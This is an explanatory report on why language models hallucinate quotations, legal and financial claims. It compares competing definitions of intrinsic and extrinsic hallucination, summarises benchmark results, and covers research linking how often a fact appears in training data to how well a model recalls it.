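# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hallucination in Language Models: Why Quotations, Law and Finance Fail More Often Than Common Knowledge

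## What a language model learns from text and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns in its training data, which contains trillions of words of earlier writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some are false, and a false answer usually reads like a true one. Researchers call fluent text a hallucination if neither the material supplied to the model nor its training data supports it. Typical examples are a court decision that does not exist and a profit figure that appears in no company filing.

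Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant fluent output detached from the source sentence, and says the field still lacks a quantitative definition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for plausible falsehoods. Many authors also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with text given to the model, from extrinsic ones, which go beyond that text or beyond the training data. Some errors don't fit neatly into any of these categories. For example, a chatbot that repeats the myth that people use only 20 percent of their brains is factually wrong, but the claim appears many times in its training data.

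This report uses one example throughout. A user asks a chatbot what Judge Marian Oduya said about the duty to inspect cargo in *Hallett v. Corrigan Freight*. The judge and the case are invented, but they represent the many real appeals decisions that a few databases carry and hardly anyone discusses. The chatbot replies with a sentence in quotation marks, which may be Judge Oduya's, another judge's, or made up.

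### From text to weights

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that an English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, commonly of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. The Japanese open model LLM-jp-4 has 196,608, and its tokenizer splits every number into single digits (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-jp-4*). Such a model must make four predictions to write the page number 1187 in a legal citation, and an error in any of them makes the citation wrong.

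Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In training, the real next token is available for comparison, so the procedure can calculate a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. The procedure then calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The weights are the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, and they are all the model retains from the text when training ends.

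Most of this learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model whose entire training process is public. The model went through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two shorter stages on selected material, and then post-training. In post-training, developers show the model example conversations, tune it towards preferred answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under one percent of the pretraining figure. Post-training strongly shapes how a model answers, but it provides far less text to learn facts from.

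Training on the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" slightly changes very many of the model's weights, making "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is". Millions of other sentences change the same weights, so the fact has no entry of its own. When a user asks a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one (often with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats. This basic procedure always produces some continuation of "In *Hallett*, Judge Oduya wrote that", but it doesn't include looking up a record of the case.

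### Why the source goes missing

The training loss depends only on tokens, so a document's source affects training only if its text states it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why models give unreliable citations. To test a remedy, they built 100,000 short documents from facts about fictitious people, gave each document an identifier, and inserted the identifier into the training text. A second stage taught the model to answer questions and cite the identifier. The model could then cite, with reasonable success, documents that the second stage had not covered.

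Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, and the model can draw on all of them when it predicts a token. In early trials for Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, this severely damaged attribution because the model tied a document's identifier to facts from neighbouring documents, so they blocked the model from drawing on other documents in the sequence. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) then moved to real documents, including Wikipedia pages and scientific papers, and appended each one's title to its end. The model could reproduce the title after a passage it had memorised word for word, but it rarely linked a paraphrased fact to the right title. Restating each fact in many forms, and training in both directions between fact and source, raised citation precision by up to 30 percentage points.

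A court opinion normally prints the case name and the judge's name near the top, but training cuts long texts into sequences of fixed length. LLM-jp-4 was limited to about 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, throughout pretraining, before a later stage extended the limit. A sentence deep in a long opinion can therefore pass through training without the judge's name in view. This is an inference from the training procedure, and how much the missing name contributes to misattribution (crediting real words to the wrong person) is an open question.

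*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) applies the term source amnesia to language models. In the psychology of memory, the term means recalling something without recalling where it came from. The comparison is loose because a person with source amnesia has usually lost a link between the memory and its source, whereas standard pretraining never makes a separate record of that link.

### Memory and supplied text

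A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone, and an answer that relies only on this knowledge is closed-book. Kalai and colleagues give a closed-book case similar to the judge example. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. Each title sounded like a thesis in the right field, but all three were wrong, as were the dates, since the dissertation is from 2001.

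If the user then pastes the *Hallett* opinion into the chat and repeats the question, the model can copy the judge's sentences from its input. A wrong quotation is now a failure of faithfulness, meaning agreement with the supplied text. In the closed-book case, no text was supplied, so the quotation could be checked only against the training data and the world.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, draw the same contrast with simpler facts. They told four models to follow a relevant document even where it contradicted what the models had learned. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Tokyo" if the document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo". If the document is about the capital of Canada instead, the model answers "Paris" from its weights. It also answers "Paris" when the document gives that answer, so the answer alone does not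 show where it came from. When the researchers asked the models for the source of an answer, the replies depended on intermediate results that the models had stored while answering. Copying those results from one run into another changed the reply in every run that qualified for the test. Within a conversation, then, models keep a usable trace of whether an answer came from the document or from memory. This trace does not identify the training document behind a memory, and the experiment does not establish that models report their sources accurately in general.

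*"Lost-in-the-Later"* (2025) avoids the question of where an output came from by counting any output that follows from the supplied text as contextual knowledge and everything else as parametric. This rule lets researchers count each kind, but if a supplied document supported the answer "Paris", the rule would class that answer as contextual even if the model hadn't used the document.

Giving a model the right text usually helps it answer correctly. *KScope* (2025) tested nine models on four datasets, with and without a supporting passage. The passage raised the share of consistently correct answers for every model and dataset, though by very different amounts. In some cases it led models to guess at random. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what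 they learned in pretraining.

### Retrieval and abstention

Users seldom paste in a whole opinion, so developers automate the step with retrieval, in which software searches a database or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Retrieval turns the closed-book question about *Hallett* into the pasted-in version, provided the search finds the right opinion and not one from another dispute involving the same freight company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with web access and other components. An error rate measured for a model may not hold for a system that uses it, or the reverse.

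The other way to avoid a false quotation is to abstain, or decline to answer. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) counts "I don't know" and "I am not sure" as abstentions, along with replies that point out a problem in the question. If Judge Oduya never sat on the case, the best reply would point that out.

Abstention is an imperfect sign of ignorance. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when models were retested on questions for which they had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option, they answered about 66 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Models also often answer questions they should decline. On the test collection *AbstentionBench* (2025), they declined nearly all the questions in one unanswerable set and hardly any in another. A model that answers every legal question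 may therefore have learned no more law than one that refuses half of them, and measurements that ignore refusals can mislead.

### Two senses of "probe"

Researchers use "probe" for two different tools. One is the question probe, a test question with a known answer, such as "Who wrote the opinion in *Hallett*?" The researcher compares the model's reply with the record. The method is simple and works on any chatbot, but a wrong reply doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the weights or that wording merely failed to elicit it.

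An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. In hallucination research, the probe usually predicts whether an answer is wrong, but probes can be trained to predict other things too.

 

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict whether a name in the output came from a supplied passage or from parametric memory. In the early layers, the activations for the two sources largely overlapped. From the middle layers onward, they separated more clearly in all three models tested. In the judge example, such a probe would read the model's internal state as it writes "Oduya". The probe needs access to the model's internals, and a correct prediction shows only that the information is present there, not that the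 model uses it.

### Common knowledge and thin coverage

Common knowledge here means facts that appear many times in the training text, in many wordings. Justice Potter Stewart's remark about obscenity in *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, "I know it when I see it", is common knowledge because textbooks, newspapers and blogs repeat it, nearly always with Stewart's name close by. Judge Oduya's sentence about cargo may occur in only one document. If that opinion is 6,000 words long, it makes up about one part in 740 million of a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's.

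How well a model learns a fact depends on the variety of wordings as well as the number of repetitions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught them to answer questions about half of those people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography in a single wording, the models could memorise the text and still score close to zero on the questions. Accuracy rose sharply when the training data gave the same facts in different styles and sentence orders. Activation probes suggested that varied wordings led the models to encode a person's attributes at the person's name, so that the name in a question was enough to retrieve them, whereas a single wording left the information spread across the surrounding words. Varied biographies for a group of "celebrities" also improved answers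 about people who had only one biography.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained twenty invented facts into a model's weights one after another. When the model had learned a fact from one repeated statement and could no longer answer any question about it, 225 of its 327 wrong responses contained material from a fact learned later. A similar error in law would be attributing a real sentence from one opinion to the judge who wrote another. The original statements still kept much of the probability that training had given them. When the experimenters put other invented facts directly into the prompt, the same updated models answered 77 percent of questions about them correctly.

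These findings make it plausible that models get rare attributions and specialised claims wrong more often than common knowledge because their training text covers them thinly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) partly supports this explanation, having found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. The explanation also makes a causal claim, which researchers can test. If thin coverage causes the errors, closed-book answers about landmark legal cases should be much better than answers about obscure ones, and including the court's opinion in the prompt should remove most of the errors. Thin coverage cannot by itself explain the errors that remain. Quotations are a harder test of the explanation, because a model can memorise a famous sentence and still attribute it to the wrong person.

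## Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination defined

The terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination help distinguish misquoting an opinion pasted into the prompt from inventing a quotation from memory. They developed in research on automatic summarisation, and their meaning has changed since.

### Summaries and their source documents

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that condense a news article into a single sentence. They call a summary hallucinated if it contains any words that the article does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article don't count. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the article, and an extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article.

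One article in the study reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This was an intrinsic hallucination, because the article mentioned both Khan and the office but did not say he had held it. Another system gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which was an extrinsic hallucination because the name appears nowhere in the article. A third system added that the election was in 2016. This was correct, but it was also extrinsic because the article did not mention the year.

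To measure how common each type was, the researchers drew 500 articles from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with the introductory sentence its journalist wrote. They collected a summary of each article from each of four systems and added the journalist's sentence as a fifth, for a total of 2,500 article-summary pairs. Three trained annotators read each pair, marked the unsupported spans and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted towards a type only if all three annotators gave that label to the same word. Their word-by-word agreement (Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was between 0.67 and 0.73.

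In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated summaries were true. They skipped the journalists' sentences, which the researchers presumed to be factual. The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each origin. A summary with both types of hallucination counts in both columns.

| Origin of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Extrinsic, but summary true |
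|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (recurrent network that can copy words from the article) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S (transformer without pretraining) | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S (transformer with pretraining) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not assessed |

The journalists added outside material more often than any of the systems did, so a high extrinsic share does not by itself mean that the summaries are false. The systems were trained on the journalists' sentences and learned to add background even when they had no relevant information to draw on. The intrinsic share distinguishes the journalists' summaries from the systems' much better. Pretraining also made a difference, since the share of summaries that were true despite containing extrinsic material was almost twice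 as high for BertS2S as for TranS2S.

Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That figure probably overstates how many individual additions were false. Annotators judged each summary as a whole, so one wrong name made it count as false even if an added date was correct, and a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) instead labels individual names and other entities in 800 summaries from a later system, BART, and distinguishes true extrinsic additions from false ones.

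### Contradicted or merely unverifiable

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, carried the two terms over to dialogue, translation, question answering and text written from tables of data. Let x be the supplied text, y the output, and C(y) the set of factual claims in y. Their definitions are then:

- **Intrinsic:** C(y) contains a claim that x refutes.
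- **Extrinsic:** C(y) contains a claim that x neither supports nor refutes.

Suppose x gives 2019 as the year in which US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine. An output that gives 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. If the output adds that China has started trials of a Covid-19 vaccine, and x does not mention China, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination, though it may well be true. Ji and colleagues note that true additions can make a text more informative, but that most researchers treat them with caution because they can't be checked against x.

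These definitions moved the boundary between the types. Maynez and colleagues looked at where the material came from, so they counted "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic. Under the newer wording, an intrinsic hallucination must contradict the source. The phrase is extrinsic by that rule, because nothing in the article about Goldsmith supported or contradicted the claim that Khan had once been mayor. The shares in the table above would differ if annotators had applied the later rule.

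The source x also depends on the task. For a summary it is the document, and for a dialogue system it is the earlier conversation, sometimes with added background facts. In question answering, Ji and colleagues found that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source. Under that definition, a wrong answer from memory is an intrinsic hallucination, whereas current usage calls it extrinsic.

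### Training data as the reference

A user who asks a chatbot a question often supplies no text except the question itself. The question "What is the capital of France?" neither supports nor refutes the answer "Paris", so the 2022 definition makes the answer an extrinsic hallucination, along with every other closed-book answer, right or wrong. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a group that includes three authors of the earlier survey, kept the two terms and changed what they refer to. With D for the model's training data, their definitions are:

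- **Intrinsic:** C(y) contains a claim that x refutes or does not support.
- **Extrinsic:** C(y) contains a claim that is not consistent with D, and that x neither supports nor refutes.

A claim is "not consistent with D" if the training data fails to support it, even if nothing in the data refutes it. One of the paper's examples shows this. A user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and the model describes its unique collections of novels. Presumably no training document denies that the shop exists, but the description is a hallucination because no document supports it. When the training data contains conflicting statements, support from any part of it is enough, so a model that repeats one side of a controversy is not hallucinating.

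The intrinsic definition makes sense only for tasks in which the output is supposed to be based on x, although its wording doesn't say so. Without that limit, it would also cover correct closed-book answers, which have no support in x either. With the limit, the correct year 2016 in the mayoral summary changes category again, from an extrinsic addition in 2020 to an intrinsic hallucination now, because the supplied article does not support it.

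Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factuality, which concerns whether a claim is true of the world. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it is consistent with the training data, so they class it as a factual error and not a hallucination. Conversely, a true answer can be a hallucination. If a supplied document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks for the location given in the document, the answer "Paris" is true but is still an intrinsic hallucination.

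They make this separation because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less, but it won't know any more facts. Retrieval can supply current facts to a model whose training data is out of date. The reference each is checked against also differs. People can dispute what is true, and the truth about "the latest Olympics" changes every four years, whereas a finished model's training data stays the same.

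*HalluLens* has three tasks for extrinsic hallucination. The first, PreciseWikiQA, has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes a new set from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation so that the questions cannot leak into later training data. Because Bang and colleagues assume that the tested models trained on Wikipedia, they count a refusal as a failure, but they report refusals separately from wrong answers, which they count as hallucinations. GPT-4o refused 4 percent of the questions and got 45 percent of the rest wrong. Llama-3.1-405B refused 57 percent and got 27 percent of the rest wrong. Llama therefore had the lower hallucination rate, but GPT-4o answered 53 percent of all the questions correctly and Llama 32 percent.

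LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for answers of at least a paragraph. Software splits each answer into separate claims and looks for support for them in Wikipedia. On average, it found support for 71 percent of the claims in a GPT-4o answer and 38 percent of those in a Mistral-Nemo answer, the lowest among the 13 models.

The last task, NonExistentRefusal, uses prompts about things that do not exist. Some are species or medicines with names assembled from parts of real names, and others are invented shops, events and products. Any description of them counts as a hallucination. Averaged over the two groups of prompts, Llama-3.1-405B accepted the false premise 7 percent of the time, GPT-4o 42 percent and Mistral-7B 86 percent. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't show how current systems perform.

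Bang and colleagues recommend existing tests for intrinsic hallucination and report that summarisation has become easy for strong models. In December 2024, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent on a public leaderboard that uses news articles and an automatic judge. This rate is not directly comparable with the 73 percent for BertS2S, because human annotators measured that rate on different articles and BertS2S had been trained on summaries full of additions.

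### Faithfulness and factuality

Another widely used division comes from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They divide hallucinations into two groups:

- **Factuality hallucinations** conflict with real-world facts or have no verifiable basis. Their examples include naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, and blaming the construction of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of a "Parisian tiger".
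- **Faithfulness hallucinations** depart from the user's instruction, from the supplied text or from the model's own earlier statements.

The distinction between faithfulness and factuality errors does not match the one between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris. The reply is unfaithful to the instruction but contradicts no supplied fact. In another, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. The model contradicts itself, an error that the 2022 definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic do not cover.

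On factuality, the disagreement is about errors that a model learned from its training data. In their survey, Huang and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations and call them "imitative falsehoods". Their example is the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved on existing designs. For Bang and colleagues, an inaccurate answer that agrees with the training data is not a hallucination. Two studies could test the same model on the same questions and report different hallucination rates for this reason alone.

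Whether an output is true is separate from whether its source supports it. In the summarisation study, between 0.4 and 1.8 percent of each of the four systems' summaries included an intrinsic hallucination but were still true. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) test ways to detect the two types, including from a model's attention patterns. In their example, the supplied text reads "Google was founded in 2001", and the model correctly answers 1998. They argue that the faithfulness and factuality split counts any true answer as faithful, but Huang and colleagues define an answer that contradicts the supplied text as unfaithful even if it is true. The example does show that a single mark of right or wrong cannot record both truth and support from the source.

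Some authors define extrinsic hallucination without separating training data from reality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses both divisions side by side and describes extrinsic hallucination as inconsistent with "training data or reality". The answer "Tokyo" is consistent with the training data but inconsistent with reality, so this wording doesn't settle whether it is an extrinsic hallucination.

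*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes to end the confusion by requiring evaluators to specify a reference world, which can be a document, a database or the real world. They must also state how much of it the model can see and which source prevails in a conflict. Each claim in C(y) is then true, false or unknown relative to that reference, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the paper's example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

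This scheme makes disagreements easy to locate, but it doesn't cover the older definitions as fully as its title suggests. In the 2022 survey, an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor refutes. Under this scheme, such a claim would have the value "unknown" and would count as a hallucination only if the evaluator treated the source as complete, so that anything absent from it was false. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases in which a model is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. However, their formal definition refers only to the claims and the reference, which can't be used to determine whether the model was uncertain.

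### Seven hard cases

The next table applies the definitions to cases where they give different or awkward results. In a closed-book case, the only supplied text is the question, so the 2022 definition makes every claim extrinsic, and the table marks these results as trivial.

| Case | Ji and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary adds a true fact that is absent from the source | Extrinsic | Intrinsic, for lack of support in the source | Not a factuality error; faithfulness unclear |
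| The source dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model answers 1998 | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness |
| A model with training data up to 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host at the end of 2024 | Extrinsic (trivial) | Factual error, not a hallucination | Factuality |
| A model repeats a misconception from its training data, that Edison invented the light bulb | Extrinsic (trivial) | Factual error, not a hallucination | Factuality |
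| A model changes the words of a quotation from the pasted *Hallett* opinion | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness, and also factuality |
| A model invents the same quotation from memory | Extrinsic (trivial) | Extrinsic | Factuality |
| A model cites a real case from memory for a rule that the court did not adopt | Extrinsic (trivial) | Extrinsic, unless a training document contains the same mistake | Factuality |

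The Google case does not fit the rough description of hallucination as text that neither the supplied material nor the training data supports, so that description needs correcting. The training data amply supports the year 1998, which is an error only because the task was to answer from the document. *FaithEval*, one of the existing tests that Bang and colleagues recommend, includes similar cases.

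Errors about events after the training cutoff are not all of the same type. The answer "Tokyo" was once true. In an example from Huang and colleagues' survey, a user asks who will be the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, and the model replies that Michelle Obama has announced her candidacy. She never did, so the training data could not have contained a reliable report of it. Unless some training document contained the rumour, the reply is an extrinsic hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition as well. To classify such an error, a researcher has to know whether the model repeated something outdated or made something up.

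Maynez and colleagues don't count paraphrases as hallucinations, so a chatbot that restates Judge Oduya's point in other words has made no error. Putting the restatement in quotation marks adds the claim that the judge used exactly those words, which the pasted opinion contradicts. A quotation also attributes the words to someone. If the chatbot credits Judge Oduya with a genuine sentence from another judge's opinion, the training data may support the wording but not the attribution. In that case, only the attribution is a hallucination.

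A real case cited for the wrong rule also combines a true claim with a false one. Because the case exists, a program that looks up citations in a database will not detect the error. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) checked scientific references from language models this way, searching for each title in an academic index. They note that a model can also attach an incorrect claim to a real reference, but they left that error for later work.

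The verdict in all these cases depends on how an evaluator divides an answer into claims. Liu and colleagues add that the division should preserve expressions of doubt. For example, if the sentence is not in the opinion, that refutes "Judge Oduya wrote" but not "Judge Oduya probably wrote."

### Checking one document or a whole corpus

A person or a program can find an intrinsic hallucination by comparing the output with one text. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a document that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and a summary that places it in Rome. Software that tests whether one sentence follows from another can often detect such a conflict.

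To classify a claim as an extrinsic hallucination under the newer definition, a researcher would have to show that nothing in the training data supports it. Training data can run to trillions of tokens, and most commercial developers do not publish theirs. Even when the data is public, a keyword search can miss a document that makes the same point in different words.

Ravichander and colleagues came closer than most. They took hallucinated facts from several tasks, searched for them in large open pretraining corpora, and sorted them into three types:

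- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, and the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a fact out of its context.
- **Type C:** neither the correct nor an incorrect fact was there.

The mix of errors varied by subject. When models invented software packages, the researchers could often find the invented names in the corpora, so these were Type B errors. When models gave US senators the wrong university, the corpora often contained the correct one, so these were Type A errors. Bang and colleagues would not count a Type B error as a hallucination if it repeated a false statement from the training data, though they might if it took a true statement out of context. The senator errors are a reason for caution about the rarity explanation, because they show that a model can fail on a fact that its training data included,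 but they do not show how often the fact occurred there.

Most researchers cannot search the training data, so they use Wikipedia or the web in its place. As a result, they count false claims as hallucinations even when the training data supports them. PreciseWikiQA counts an answer as hallucinated if it disagrees with the answer drawn from the Wikipedia page, without checking whether other training documents contain the model's answer. A model that repeats a mistake from a web forum in its training data therefore fails the test, although its answer is not a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition. In practice, the task measures factual accuracy on facts found in Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues report that it ranks models much like SimpleQA, a test built to measure factuality. This is consistent with the task measuring factual accuracy, but the rankings would also agree if models that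 make more factual errors also hallucinate more.

The opposite error can occur when a true claim is missing from Wikipedia. A court opinion may be in the training data through a legal database but have no Wikipedia article. If a model described the *Hallett* ruling correctly, a checker that consulted only Wikipedia would find no support and count the description as hallucinated. LongWiki has some of this risk even for well-documented subjects, because its checker receives only the passages that a similarity search returns.

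The web covers more, but it includes pages published after a model's training ended, so an answer that agrees with older training data can look like a hallucination. Bang and colleagues left web search out of LongWiki for this reason. They did use a search engine to check that their invented shops and products do not exist. If a search finds nothing, the training data probably has nothing on the subject either. This is not certain, because pages disappear from the web and search engines do not index everything.

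Wikipedia is also a poor proxy for the obscure facts that matter most to the rarity explanation. LongWiki leaves out the five hardest of ten difficulty levels, which represent the least prominent pages, because models would refuse too many of the questions. We can therefore learn little from its results about thinly covered subjects, and most court opinions and company filings are probably more obscure than the pages it keeps.

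Reference answers can also be wrong or too simple. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of PreciseWikiQA's reference answers and found that 2.8 percent were incorrect. They found an oversimplified answer in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Asked who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar," Llama-3.1 models replied that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud without solid evidence. The reference answer is that nobody knows, and the scoring marked the models' reply incorrect. Liu and colleagues recommend naming the exact reference, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, and treating the result as a measure of agreement with that reference, not of truth in general.

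### Working definitions

In this report, an intrinsic hallucination is a claim that contradicts the supplied text, or that the text does not support when the task was to answer from it. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim made from memory that nothing in the training data supports, directly or by inference. The claim includes the wording and the speaker for a quotation, and the source's existence and contents for a citation.

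A false statement that the training data supports is a factual error, not a hallucination. Studies of closed-book answers seldom examine the training data, so most of the "hallucination rates" they report are rates of factual error. Some of those errors may be misconceptions or outdated facts that the model learned from its training data, and sparse coverage of the topic in that data would not explain them.

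## How often a fact appears in training and how well it is recalled

If thin coverage causes closed-book errors, a model should recall a fact more reliably the more often its training text states it. Researchers first tested this by comparing models' answers with counts of relevant training documents. Such comparisons can't rule out that questions about rare facts are harder for other reasons, so later experiments changed the training text, either by adding invented facts a known number of times or by deleting documents and training again. Most of these studies count any failure to give the right answer as an error, whether the model abstained or made something up.

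### Documents and page views

Many facts appear only a few times in the training data, and researchers call them the long tail. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched 2.1 terabytes of training text with software that recognises people, places and other entities. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They then asked several models the questions closed-book. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent correctly when about ten documents mentioned both entities, and over 55 percent when ten thousand did.

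Famous people appear in many documents, so the count of shared documents might have measured fame rather than coverage of the particular fact. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked at questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents. Within this group, neither the number of documents about the question's subject nor the number about the answer still predicted accuracy. People who could see the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, where the models did worst, so confusing questions are unlikely to explain the models' trend. This comparison doesn't show how hard the facts are to remember, because only the models had to recall them.

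A second 2022 study, *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure of frequency that is easier to obtain, the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. It introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 types of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 percent. The largest GPT-3 model scored 19 percent on those questions and about 35 percent on the whole set.

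How much accuracy rose with popularity depended on the type of question. Accuracy on questions about film directors rose steadily with page views, but accuracy on questions about countries was high at every level of popularity, because a model can often guess a country from a name. A correct answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored the fact.

Both studies also tested models that were given text to consult. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most on the rarest facts, and the models then did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. In the PopQA study, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool beat GPT-3 without one on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. On popular subjects, however, retrieval sometimes made large models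 less accurate by giving them misleading passages.

### Counts in open training data

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia alone, so that they would know the exact training text. They labelled the entities in every passage, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted PopQA accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone. The models correctly answered 66 percent of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4 percent of all PopQA questions, most of which concern rare facts.

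How often a fact appeared in training did not fully determine whether a model learned it. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps and compared each result with the previous one. Between tests, the model learned 8 percent of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot 5.2 percent of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Among the frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of mentions that named both entities explicitly. Explicit naming may help a model learn, but the researchers have not tested this by changing the text.

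Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured frequency more narrowly, by counting the sentences that named both entities in a fact. They trained eight models, with four different designs and 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. The test offered a list of answers for each fact, and the models had to give the true statement the highest probability. They did so for 26 to 33 percent of the facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and for 79 to 89 percent of the others. Design made a much smaller difference than frequency.

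Christoph and colleagues summarised the relation with a curve, where x is the number of sentences and α measures how efficiently a model learns:

chance of error = 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The fitted values of α ran from 0.084 to 0.120. Even at the highest value, a fact must appear about 320 times as often to halve the chance of error. However, the curve underestimates accuracy on frequent facts. It predicts that the best model will be correct 62 percent of the time on facts that appear in 1,024 sentences, but that model scored 85 percent on facts that appear in at least that many.

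None of these counts shows that the text states the fact. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested this more directly for nanochat, a family of small models trained on an open collection of 97 million web documents. For each of 14,180 questions, they retrieved up to 100 documents, kept those that contained the answer, and asked a language model whether the surrounding passage answered the question. At least one document passed this check for 66 percent of the questions in one set and 71 percent in the other.

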